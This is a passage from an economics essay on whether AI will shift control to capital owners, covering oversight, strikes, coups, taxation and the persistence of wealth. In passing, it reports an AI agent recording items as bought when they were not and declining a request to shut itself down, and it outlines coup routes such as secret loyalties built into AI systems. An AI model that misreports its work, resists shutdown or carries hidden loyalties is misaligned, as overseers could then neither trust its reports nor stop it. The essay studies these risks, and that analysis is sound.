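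The opposing view is that approval becomes a formality once the approver can no longer follow the work. Andon Labs takes this position in its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, which calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". British law still requires the monarch's assent to every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and in practice Parliament decides what becomes law.

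An approver who cannot judge the work has to rely on the AI's description of it, which may be wrong. Andon Labs had an agent called Vendo buy supplies for a Fortune conference. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. An approver who checked only Vendo's notes would have thought it had bought those items.

Proper checking also takes time that competitors may not spend. If an AI system makes 500 decisions a day and each takes five minutes to review, the firm needs more than five full-time reviewers. A rival that reviews one decision in fifty needs less than an hour of review a day, and will save money until an unchecked decision goes badly wrong, which might take years.

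The hospital comparison also assumes that the board can find another surgeon. Suppose an AI system's decisions earn the owners $1 million a year less than the decisions they would have made. If replacing the system costs $400,000 in lost business, they recover that in about five months. If nobody else knows how the firm works any more, replacing it might cost $6 million and take six years to recover, so the owners may reasonably keep it. The system's decisions can then differ greatly from what the owners want, even if it never disobeys an order.

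Replacing one copy of a model with another would achieve little. If most firms used the same few models, a developer could release an update that changed how thousands of companies were run, without their owners or executives having chosen the change.

The first view describes firms in 2026 better, since people can still recognise many of AI's mistakes and take back the work they gave it. This view would also hold in the physical-first order. The second view becomes more convincing as AI's plans improve and firms dismiss the employees who could have checked them. Premise 2 is therefore weakest in the cognitive-first order, which is now under way.

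### How to tell approval from control

An obvious measure is how often people overrule the AI's proposals, but a low rate can mean either that the proposals are good or that the supervision is poor. Suppose two managers each reject 20 out of 1,000 proposals. The first manager's AI made 20 bad proposals, and the manager caught them all. The second manager's AI made 200, and the manager caught a tenth of them. To tell the managers apart, a firm could secretly add 50 proposals with serious flaws. The first should reject nearly all of these and the second about five. Seymour Cash refused about one request in nine, so even a fairly high rate of refusal doesn't prove that the supervision is good.

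The firm could also switch the system off for a day, at a time it chooses. Andon Market inadvertently had a similar test in June, when two doctors came to buy something while Luna was offline. The Next Web reports that the human employee could not take their money because nobody had authorised staff to accept payment. The doctors then spent about two weeks arranging to buy the mugs by email. Selling a mug takes no special skill, so the problem was that staff lacked permission. A firm that had also lost the necessary skills would take much longer to recover.

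Whoever has the authority to switch the system off must be able to do so without its cooperation. A Fortune employee asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. That may have been the right response to someone without authority, since Vendo had also rejected a forged letter of approval. But if its owners had no other way to stop it, such as closing its bank account, they would have been relying on it to recognise them and agree to shut down.

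It also matters who first proposes major decisions. The Next Web notes that every major decision at Andon Market had followed a prompt from a person. If an AI proposed most of a firm's acquisitions, dismissals and changes of strategy without being asked, the firm's executives would be reacting to an agenda the AI had set. Board minutes could show whether this was happening, provided the AI didn't write them.

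Petersson suggests that companies let an AI run a simulated copy of the business alongside the real one, to find out where the AI fails. The same exercise could test the executives. Each time they disagreed with the AI, the firm would record both choices and later judge which had been better. These judgements would be imprecise, because nobody can observe how the rejected choice would have turned out. But if the executives' choices were better in 70 of 100 disagreements, their judgement would be worth paying for, while if they were better in only 30, shareholders would have a financial reason to stop them from overruling the AI.

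## What power workers and governments keep over the owners of machines

The other half of premise 3 is that workers lose bargaining power to owners. People without capital can put pressure on owners by refusing to work, by voting, and because the government depends on them to pay taxes and staff its police and army. How long each source of pressure lasts depends partly on which kind of work machines take over first.

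| Source of pressure | Physical-first order | Cognitive-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to work | Manual workers lose it; engineers and office staff keep it | Office workers lose it; drivers, electricians and builders keep it |
| Voting | The law is unchanged, but displaced workers are probably a minority | The law is unchanged, and displaced workers could be a majority |
| Paying taxes | Governments can still tax office workers' wages | Governments lose much of their best-paid tax base |
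| Staffing the police and army | Machines could replace soldiers and guards, while people command and repair them | AI does surveillance and planning, while people make arrests and carry weapons |

The vote is the only power workers have that doesn't depend on their being useful to someone. It could also matter more if cognitive work is automated before physical work. Well over half of American workers are in cognitive occupations, so if most of them lost income, they could decide elections. Displaced manual workers would need allies to do the same. But an election constrains owners only if officials carry out the result and the police enforce it.

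### Strikes

In October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. They won a 62% pay rise over six years and a new contract that limited port automation. Even if AI could have done all of the shipping companies' office work, the companies would still have needed dockworkers to unload their ships.

Automating office work could make such strikes more powerful. Suppose, as in the earlier two-input example, that AI has raised cognitive work ninefold, people do all the physical work, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. If a fifth of the physical workers strike, output falls by 18%. Before AI, the same strike would have reduced output by 11%. If robots had instead raised physical work ninefold, and people did only a ninth of it, output would fall by about 0.2%. A strike at a power station could do far more damage than any of these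 strikes, because nothing replaces electricity at short notice.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that unions will lose leverage because employers will have AI alternatives. In physical work, employers won't have that alternative until robots can do the job, but before then they might be able to replace workers with people who have lost office jobs. Strikes would therefore remain most effective in jobs that take years to learn or require a licence, such as maintaining a power grid.

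Workers who take instructions from AI through a phone or earpiece would be in a weak position individually, since much of the skill would be in the software. Employers could also use the same devices to find out who was organising a strike. As a group, the workers could still stop production, because there would be nobody else to carry out the AI's plans.

If physical work is automated first, owners could afford to keep their engineers happy. In the earlier factory example, robots replaced 2,000 workers and depend on 20 engineers. If the workers had earned $40,000 each, the factory would save $80 million a year in wages, before paying for the robots. Giving each engineer an extra $400,000 a year would cost a tenth of that. The engineers would have a lot of bargaining power, but little reason to use it for the people the robots had replaced.

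### Soldiers, police and coups

In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers held back, and legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law. The president lost office within months.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that human soldiers restrain a government. If the government treats the people its soldiers come from too badly, it risks being overthrown, and soldiers can also refuse particular orders. A robot has no family among the population, and it refuses an order only if its makers designed it to.

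*The Intelligence Curse* cites research on the ancient shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Robot armies could reverse that change, since a ruler who could afford enough robots would need few human soldiers.

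*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines the most extreme result, the seizure of a country. Anyone who attempts this today needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. If obedient AI systems did these jobs, far fewer people could refuse to cooperate.

If a plot needs 50 officers and each independently has a 90% chance of cooperating, the chance that all 50 cooperate is about 0.5%. With only five officers, the chance is 59%. Real officers watch what the others do, so their decisions are not independent, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer ways to fail.

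Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a coup, which need different kinds of AI:

- **Loyal replacements.** A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Replacing soldiers and guards would take robots that can patrol, recognise people and fire on command, which need not be general. Replacing the civil service would take AI that can do most office work.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others rely on. A secret override in the software of military robots would be a crude version, and it needs no general AI. A system that hid its purpose through years of testing and passed it on to its successors would have to be far more capable.
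- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep for itself AI that is better than people at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. This route depends on very advanced cognitive AI, and could begin without robots.

A leader with robot soldiers could therefore break strikes and protests before general AI existed. The leader would still need human officials and technicians to govern, but they are fewer than an army and easier to reward. If office work is automated first, the leader still needs people to make arrests, although AI surveillance could help identify which of them are likely to refuse.

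These dangers are better evidence that workers would lose power than that owners would gain it, because a president or general could use any of the three routes and might then take the owners' companies. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build AI that refuses to help with coups, which would replace some of the protection human soldiers provide now.

### The intelligence curse

A government could also neglect its people without any coup. Drago and Laine argue that states invest in schools, courts and infrastructure largely because productive citizens pay more tax. A state funded by oil has less reason to do so. Countries with abundant natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect a similar "intelligence curse" once governments and companies earn their money from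 AI, because educating or employing most people would no longer bring them a return.

They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In the average OECD country, 11.5% came from corporate taxes in 2022. Norway gets about 30% from oil, Saudi Arabia gets 75% from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining.

These figures are also a problem for the argument. Norway and Congo depend on natural resources to about the same degree, yet Norway is one of the world's wealthiest countries and nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The source of a government's money cannot explain that difference by itself.

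Institutions that predate the oil money explain more of it. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable, mostly honest civil service long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

A country can stay democratic after finding resource wealth even if it was poor before. Botswana was among the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, found diamonds soon afterwards and has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence. But in Venezuela, four decades of competitive elections did not stop later oil-funded governments from dismantling democracy.

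The oil analogy therefore suggests better odds for established democracies than the word "curse" does. But it doesn't test the extreme case, a state that needs almost none of its people's work, because no such state exists. Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians to teach, police the streets and run the oil platforms.

A cognitive-first economy would not reach that point quickly either. Americans spend nearly half their working time on physical tasks, whereas a small workforce can run an oil field. Until robots could do most of those physical tasks, governments and companies would have a reason to keep a large part of the population healthy and trained.

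In autocracies, how much people benefit from resource income seems to depend on how much their rulers fear them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, find that credible threats of revolt lead such rulers to build welfare states.

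Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones would leave rulers with less to fear. If they are right, people in autocracies would lose their main protection when robots replaced soldiers, even without general AI.

### Whether taxes can follow the income

If income moves from workers to owners, governments that mainly tax wages could run short of money. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large the shortfall would be in the European Union.

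Their model has a private sector and a public-service sector, which includes education, health care and defence. Machines can do a fraction of the tasks in each. Public services depend more on workers, whose pay makes up 78% of the value added there, compared with 46% in the private sector. Governments tax labour income at 37.0%, and capital income and consumption at 19.6% each.

In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all private-sector tasks and 2.5% of public-service tasks. If tax rates stay the same, the deficit changes by

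1.196 × change in public services' share − 0.174 × change in labour's share

Both shares are fractions of total value added. The 0.174 is the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital. The first number is above 1 because public services, unlike private purchases, bring in no consumption tax.

The result depends on what happens to public services as the economy grows:

| Effect, as a percentage of value added | Services grow with demand | Services stay fixed |
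|---|---|---|
| Change in public services' share | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Shift of income from labour to capital | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 | −1.54 |

Output grows by 12.3% in the first case and 14.0% in the second. Automation therefore helps the budget if citizens accept the same schools and hospitals as the economy grows, but harms it if they want services to keep up. Services could grow by 7.3% without increasing the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%. The deficit rises even if machines take over tasks equally fast in both sectors.

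An increase of 0.87% of value added is substantial, about two-thirds of what the EU expects ageing to add to public spending between 2022 and 2070. Governments could cover it without a new kind of tax system by raising the tax on capital income from 19.6% to about 21.3%, since capital receives about 53% of income after the change.

Europe would also still be far from an oil state in this scenario. Labour taxes fall only from 43% to 40% of the revenue in the model, so governments would still have a strong financial interest in people's work.

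Bastani and colleagues leave out unemployment, which would raise spending on benefits. They also assume that investors supply any amount of capital at the same return, so wages rise. If the capital stock is fixed, wages fall instead, but the effects on the deficit are smaller.

Foreign ownership is a more serious problem. If foreigners supply all the additional capital, the deficit rises even when public services stay fixed. The owners spend their income abroad, where the government can't tax their consumption, and it may not be able to tax their capital income either. A country whose AI and robots belong to foreign companies could therefore have much less power over the owners than the country where they live.

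The same accounting gives a rough estimate of the tax rate full automation would require. Labour and capital taxes together now raise about 28.6% of value added, so if wages disappeared, a 28.6% tax on capital income would raise the same share. Replacing the former workers' after-tax pay, now about a third of value added, would take another 16% if the economy had doubled in size, for a total rate of about 45%.

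That rate applies to owners' income before they pay to replace worn-out machines. If replacement took a third of that income, the tax would be about 67% of the rest. Norway already taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, but an oil field cannot move to another country, whereas a company can choose where to build its next data centre. Governments could therefore raise the money if they could stop owners from moving it where it can't be taxed.

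### Workers and states as owners

Governments could also regulate, for example by requiring a licensed person to drive a train. This protects the driver's bargaining power but raises costs for the public.

The labour economist Richard Freeman prefers to have workers own the machines. In IZA World of Labor, he asks readers to imagine a robot that can do their job and earn their pay. If they own the robot, they keep their income and gain free time, but if somebody else owns it, they have to look for other work, probably at lower pay. Freeman doubts that unions or redistribution could solve this, because unions have weakened and ageing populations strain public budgets.

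He proposes that workers receive shares through employee trusts, stock options, profit-sharing or discounted purchases, and cites John Lewis in Britain and Mondragon in Spain as models. Firms with such plans perform better on average, though this may be partly because successful firms can afford them. Workers would benefit from owning shares even if this did not improve the firm's performance.

But ordinary saving would be too slow. Someone who earns $40,000 a year, saves a tenth of it and gets a 5% return would have about $86,000 after 15 years. That would yield $4,300 a year, 11% of the lost wage. If general AI raised returns to 20%, the same savings would yield about $17,000 a year. Replacing the whole wage at 5% would take $800,000 and nearly 50 years of saving. Workers would therefore need large grants of shares and have to bargain for them while employers still needed their work.

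Employee ownership also leaves out people who have no employer, whom a public fund could include. Norway's fund owns more than $300,000 of assets per citizen, so spending 3% a year provides about $9,000 each. An American fund of the same size per person would need about $100 trillion, roughly three years of US output.

Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution would make people more dependent on the state at a time when it needs them less. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive, but one that hands out income from AI can threaten to withhold it. Giving citizens shares in their own names would reduce this danger, because the government would have to seize property rather than just cut a benefit. Citizens would still need courts and police to protect their shares.

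### When owners lose influence too

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even owners could lose influence, along with everyone else, in a process they call gradual disempowerment. This could happen without any AI system disobeying, as companies hand more decisions to AI to keep up with their competitors and governments do the same to keep up with other governments.

Suppose two firms start at the same size. One has people review its AI's decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the other grows by 10% without review. After 30 years, the first firm produces only a fifth of their combined output. Its owners may still understand what it does, but most of the economy's output now comes from AI decisions that people don't review.

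Consumer spending now makes up about 70% of American output, so companies have to produce what people want. If AI systems controlled more of the spending, companies would increasingly produce for those systems. In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people live well but no longer steer the economy. In the extreme version, they cannot afford enough land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

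The argument is more convincing about control than about income. Owners who leave every decision to AI can still demand dividends or sell their shares, as long as the law protects their ownership. They would become poor only if AI-run firms kept the profits or governments stopped enforcing property rights. Either could happen only after AI had taken over much of management and administration, so the danger arises mainly if general intelligence is automated before physical work.

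Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios leave out organised resistance. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up disempowerment but not feedback that slows it. This is slightly unfair, since they do consider whether governments could restrain companies, and argue that this would make people more dependent on governments. But they say little about how people might fight back.

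Jedlička also points out that people react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI. The change could come before the AI exists. The American dockworkers also acted on what they expected, on a small scale, when they bargained over machines that had not yet replaced them.

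Expectations can also work against workers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies may stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, and people may stop learning those jobs. Early resistance is possible, but Jedlička's argument doesn't show that it is likely to succeed. Physical workers have the best chance, because they could still stop production until 5 to 25 years after general AI arrives, if the earlier estimate of the gap is right. Office workers would have to rely on their votes much sooner.

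## How to test whether ownership gained early would last after general AI

Premise 4 of the control argument is that people who gain a strong position before general AI will keep it afterwards. Most past fortunes have not lasted. Christiano notes in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014) that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on today's world, but he thinks general AI could make the distribution much more permanent.

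### Why wealth has not simply reproduced itself

Christiano starts with a model he calls naive, in which people use today's resources to produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls the resources controls what they produce. If everyone reinvested everything, the economy would grow but each owner's share would stay the same. In practice some owners spend more than others, so the most patient gradually acquire nearly everything, and then the shares stop changing.

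The model doesn't fit today's economy, because the most important resource is people, and nobody can own the next generation. Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to wages. If everybody saves the same fraction of their income and the world's capital doubles, this owner gets 0.3% of the new capital and ends up with 0.65% of the total.

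Christiano expects machine labour to remove this obstacle and three others:

| With human labour | With machine labour |
|---|---|
| Each generation forms its own values | Owners can choose the values of the machines they build |
| Most income goes to wages, which owners of capital cannot capture | Someone with 1% of the machines earns about 1% of the income from labour |
| Governments tax large fortunes and redistribute the money | Machines might win political rights and defend the values they share with their owners |
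| Owners die, and their heirs and managers want different things | A machine with the owner's values could manage the fortune indefinitely |

The row about political rights is the least convincing because it would require states to give machines a vote or something like it. The other rows depend on developers being able to give machines the values that owners want, which developers can do only imperfectly today.

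Christiano considers the conclusion plausible but far from certain. It also supports only half of premise 4. In his model, general AI would preserve the distribution of wealth that exists shortly after it arrives. He warns that a lot of wealth could change hands during the transition, perhaps going to machines whose values differ greatly from ours. The conclusion would therefore apply to early owners only if they kept their wealth through the transition.

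### What money could buy

Rudolf Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives a more concrete reason why early owners might stay ahead. Talent is hard to buy today because rich people often can't tell who is talented, talented people are scarce, and many of them care more about their own projects than about pay. For example, the Wright brothers, who ran a bicycle shop, flew before Samuel Langley, who had far more funding for his aeroplane.

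AI would remove most of these difficulties. Once one AI system was a brilliant researcher, anybody with enough chips could run copies of it and have them work on whatever they wanted. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI without finding human founders. People without capital would lose their best chances of getting rich or influential through exceptional work.

Laine doesn't expect politics to undo the resulting inequality. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes the large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Even the best case that The Intelligence Curse describes is a society like a richer, more static Norway, in which people are powerful because a relative worked at OpenAI before AGI.

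But copying talent would also help newcomers. If everyone can rent the same AI researcher, someone with a large fortune could rent more copies but not better ones. They would stay ahead, but might not increase their lead. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises Laine as arguing that everyone would have about equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return, so all existing fortunes would grow at the same rate.

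### When more capital no longer lowers its return

In a 2025 essay, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they expect large fortunes to pull further ahead. The economist Thomas Piketty had claimed that inequality keeps growing unless wars or other shocks interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital accumulation used to correct itself.

They compare owners of capital with people who own the only oases in a desert. One owner can earn more by digging another well, but if all of them keep digging, water eventually becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits. Machines have had a similar effect, as in the earlier example of the hammers. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this for the United States, where it found that capital does not easily replace labour.

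If robots needed no workers, they would stay useful however many there were, so owners could keep reinvesting without driving down their returns. Nearly all income would eventually go to capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

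But people own different mixes of assets. The wealthiest tenth of Americans own 93% of the publicly traded shares held by households, while about half the wealth of the poorer half is in real estate. An ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might become useful for solar panels. Trammell and Patel therefore consider a Gini coefficient of 0.95 possible even before differences in saving and returns raise it further.

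Starting rich would not be enough to stay ahead. Suppose capital earns 20% a year. If an owner reinvests half of that, their wealth grows by 10% a year, and after about eight years it has halved relative to that of a rival who reinvests everything. Heirs who spent a fortune would have no way to earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect families to tie up more money in trusts that restrict spending.

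Owners also have to avoid ruin. Suppose an investment has a 60% chance of doubling the money and a 40% chance of losing it all. Betting everything each time gives the highest average result, but only about 0.6% of people who did so would have anything left after ten rounds. Betting a fifth of one's wealth each time, as the Kelly rule recommends, gives the fastest typical growth, about 2% a round. Trammell and Patel expect the wealth of people who invest roughly this way to eventually outgrow everyone else's.

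Their argument therefore supports a narrower claim than premise 4. Early owners would stay on top only if they were very rich, spent little and took the right amount of risk. Executives who spent their gains from the interval on living well would fall behind.

### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a tax on capital whose rate rises with wealth, ideally in every country. They also suggest taxing large inheritances and requiring very rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth. If capital grew by 20% a year and a tax transferred 5% of early owners' wealth to other people each year, the early owners' share of capital would halve in about 16 years, ignoring any effect of the tax on growth.

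Fast growth would make such a tax easier to escape. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of this capital as the other after about eight years if the return is 5% a year, and after about seven months if it is 100%. Robot factories would also be less tied to places with skilled workers, and the country that attracted most of these factories might soon be too powerful for others to punish.

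Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the tax could fail even if every country adopted it, because people can respond by saving less. Suppose that 40% of tasks are automated in the earlier task model and that savers insist on a fixed return after tax. A 50% tax on capital income then doubles the pre-tax return machines must earn, so investors let the stock of machines shrink by 68%, and wages fall by 37%. Workers would end up 16% poorer even if they received all the tax revenue.

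This is a serious objection to a high capital tax while people still earn wages. It assumes that savers won't accept a lower return and that enough time has passed for machines to wear out. In the first years after a surprise tax, most of the machines would still be there, and owners would bear most of the cost. The objection also gets weaker as wages become a smaller part of people's income.

Albrecht also questions whether labour's share would ever fall to nearly zero. It could drop from 60% to 30% and then stabilise. For capital to grow without limit, its return would have to stay above what savers require plus the value that machines lose each year. If savers require 3% and AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, partly because better models come out, each new machine must return more than 33%, no matter how many already exist.

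His view that perfect substitution would make labour worthless is less persuasive. In the earlier task model, workers still received a fifth of income under full automation, and their share would approach zero only if the number of machines kept growing.

However, Premise 4 doesn't require labour's share to reach zero. Early owners could keep their lead with labour's share at 20% if workers spent their wages and rarely bought capital. Albrecht's point about obsolescence is more relevant to early owners, because obsolescence affects the machines they already own.

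### When some people are better at holding capital

*Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2024) models an economy in which everyone can work and save, but capital loses value faster when workers hold it than when owners do. This difference represents the lower returns that ordinary savers tend to get. Bond and Kremens put the gap at 1 to 3 percentage points a year after allowing for risk.

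Each year, machines take over a fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. Capital eventually receives all income if

θ > (1 − σ) × (*A* − δ − ρ)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *A* is the yearly output of a dollar of capital when machines do everything, δ is the fraction of owners' capital that wears out each year, and ρ measures how impatient people are. If automation is slower than this, owners build machines fast enough to keep labour scarce, and labour's share of income stabilises.

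Bond and Kremens estimate *A* at 11.1% or more, δ at 4.3% and ρ at 2%. With σ at 0.5, the threshold for θ is about 2.4% a year, a rate that would halve the remaining human tasks every 29 years. From US data for 1970 to 2019, they infer that θ was about 0.9%, well below the threshold.

That period ended before language models could do office work. Korinek and colleagues describe modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for AI use in 2030. If AI fully automated all the work it is used for in these scenarios, the remaining human work would shrink by about 0.8%, 3% and 9% a year, respectively. The actual declines would be smaller because AI would only help people with some of that work, but the decline in the substantial scenario could still exceed the threshold.

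According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model if automation becomes advanced enough. Bond and Kremens add that the speed of automation matters too. Above their threshold, workers start to live partly on investments but earn worse returns, so they fall further and further behind. If two people each invest $100,000 and one earns 8% a year while the other earns 6%, the first has nearly twice as much after 35 years.

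In this model, owners stay ahead because they keep investing better, and being early is only a small part of their advantage. If AI gave everybody the same investment advice, as Laine's argument assumes, the gap in how well people invest could shrink or disappear. Trammell and Patel doubt that it would disappear entirely, because fast-growing private companies often accept money only from large investors.

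Bond and Kremens also compare two ways of guaranteeing workers a share of income: taxing capital and slowing automation. With their estimates and moderate assumptions about how people respond to returns, the economy grows by about 2.4% a year without either. A tax that guarantees workers a fifth of national income reduces growth to 1.3%, while slowing automation enough to guarantee the same share reduces it to 0.4%. The tax does better here than in Albrecht's argument because wages are already a negligible part of the economy.

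### Whether the law would still protect owners

All these calculations assume that a legal claim to a factory still lets its owner collect the profits. Ben Thompson doubts this in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it strange that AI could do everything yet remain under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI. If they kept control and had abundant goods, he would expect their ideas about property to change a great deal.

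He also expects people to keep paying for human work because a human did it, and asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everybody has what they need. That may be a good answer to worries about poverty, but premise 4 is about who is in charge, and people could be comfortable without having any say in what the machines do.

Owners could lose their fortunes even if property law survives. If there is a 2% chance each year that a government or revolutionaries confiscate large fortunes, an owner has a 67% chance of avoiding confiscation for 20 years, but only a 13% chance of avoiding it for a century. Faster growth helps owners increase their lead before this happens, but it doesn't make the lead permanent. Robot soldiers could make revolution less likely, but whoever commanded them could still seize the owners' wealth.

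In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but rejects several of those assumptions. Trammell and Patel assume that people survive, remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions about it when AI is far more intelligent than they are, and can rely on property rights however large their holdings become. Zvi thinks it unlikely that all of this would be true in a world of superhuman AI.

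His most useful question for testing premise 4 is whether AI systems could own property. They might find it hard to trade and run businesses without that right, but if they had it, their wealth could legally outgrow that of human owners, because an AI does not need to spend its income on food or a house. Zvi adds that AI systems might eventually cooperate to take human property while respecting each other's, as people have often done to rich groups with little power.

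If an AI system manages a fund for a client but doesn't own it, the gains belong to the client. Human owners as a group therefore lose nothing, provided they can still tell the system what to do. This condition raises the principal-agent problem again, because a client who understands nothing about the investments may legally own them but have no control over them.

Zvi is less worried than Trammell and Patel about inequality itself. If everyone had a thousand times as much as today and lived indefinitely, he would not mind other people owning galaxies, as long as their wealth did not give them power over everyone else. He also points out that an inheritance tax would raise little if nobody died.

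### What happened to the landowners

Beren argues that human owners would lose most of their share of the economy even if everyone respected their property rights. His main example is the landowning aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when railways, canals and factories needed huge investments. Within one or two centuries, aristocrats had become minor figures in most industrial countries, often without a revolution.

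He attributes part of this to a change in what counted as capital. For centuries capital had mostly been farmland, which gave modest, predictable returns. Factories were riskier but could return much more, and a successful owner could build the next factory with the profits from the last. Some industrialists started with a small loan and overtook families that had owned land for generations. General AI could create equally unfamiliar assets, and today's owners might be slow to recognise them.

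Owning a small part of everything would solve this problem but is hard to do. An index fund buys companies already listed, but much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. An investor with 1% of every public company therefore owns about 0.81% of that capital. If public companies doubled in value while private ones grew tenfold, the investor's share would drop to 0.46%, even though their wealth had doubled.

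Beren also describes how newcomers capture value when owners don't know what their assets are worth to others. Feudal landlords could take almost everything a tenant produced beyond subsistence, because they knew how much grain a field would yield. Suppose instead that a landlord has 20 plots, of which 19 are worth $100 a year each to farmers and one is worth $1,000 a year to a manufacturer. If the landlord has to set a single rent, charging $100 brings in $2,000, while charging $1,000 brings in only $1,000. The landlord therefore charges $100, and the manufacturer keeps $900 to invest in another factory.

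AI agents that rented land, money or computing power from people could build up their own wealth in the same way. Only a monopoly that knew exactly what each customer could pay would prevent this. Beren expects humanity's wealth to keep growing for a long time, but humanity's share of the economy to shrink towards zero.

Governments also weakened the aristocracy by taxing estates and giving more people the vote. But some families did very well because of where their land was. The Grosvenors acquired fields west of London through a marriage in 1677, the city grew over them, and the family is still among the richest in Britain. An asset that people cannot reproduce, and that a new economy needs, can keep its value through an industrial revolution.

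No aristocrat could own an industrialist, but a company can own the AI that starts and runs its new businesses. The gains that used to go to founders would then go to the owners of existing capital. Christiano makes a similar reply to the objection that owners lose some of their gains by chance. He argues that if somebody else picks up those gains, being in a position to do so is valuable, and owners can buy such positions too.

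This reply fails if the newcomers are not for sale. An AI agent would be like the industrialist if it legally owned its earnings, but not if it belonged to an investment fund. Beren sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent agents, though he thinks firms might gradually give their agents more autonomy. To keep wealth from passing to independent agents, he proposes preventing the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves.

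### How fast newcomers would dilute the owners

Beren calls it essentially mathematically impossible for existing owners to keep their position in a growing economy unless they capture 100% of the new value. He argues that their share would decline geometrically even if only 1% went to others. This is true over unlimited time, but at 1% the decline would be so slow that it would hardly matter.

Suppose early owners start with all the capital, which then doubles. If a fraction ℓ of their gains goes to newcomers, the owners have 2 − ℓ times as much as before, so each doubling multiplies their share of the total by 1 − ℓ/2. If newcomers receive this fraction continuously instead of once per doubling, they can reinvest it sooner, and the owners' share halves after 1/ℓ doublings.

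| Fraction of gains that leaks | Doublings until the owners' share halves, one leak per doubling | Doublings if the leak is continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 100 |
| 10% | 13.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2 |

The Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses, so energy use could double only about 44 times before it needed all of the Sun's output. If early owners started with all capital and lost 1% of its growth to others, they would still own 74% to 80% of all capital after those doublings. If they lost 30% of the growth and the economy doubled every two years, their share would halve in seven to nine years.

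Whether premise 4 holds therefore depends mainly on the rate of leakage. Beren guesses that existing owners get less than half of new value today but offers no measurement. We could estimate the rate by comparing the growth of a group's wealth with the growth of all wealth. If the group's holdings rose from $100 to $170 while all wealth doubled, the group missed out on 30% of the growth it needed to keep its share. Part of that shortfall would come from the group's own spending, which lowers its share just as leakage does.

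Workers' savings also reduce the early owners' share of capital. In Christiano's example, owners received 30% of output and everyone saved at the same rate, so 70% of new capital went to other people. General AI would weaken this effect by replacing paid work, but AI agents might reduce the owners' share in the same way if they could keep what they earned.

The calculation also assumes that none of the newcomers' gains flow back to existing owners. But existing owners could lend to the newcomers, rent them land or buy shares in their companies. If 30% of the owners' gains went to newcomers and 10% of the newcomers' gains went back to the owners, the owners' share would settle at 25% instead of falling to zero. With that share, they might keep some influence but lose control.

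A smaller share can also be worth a lot. With a 30% leak, the early owners' share halves after 4.3 doublings of the economy. The economy is then about 19 times as large, so they are nearly ten times as rich. Premise 4 could therefore be right about their income and wrong about their control.

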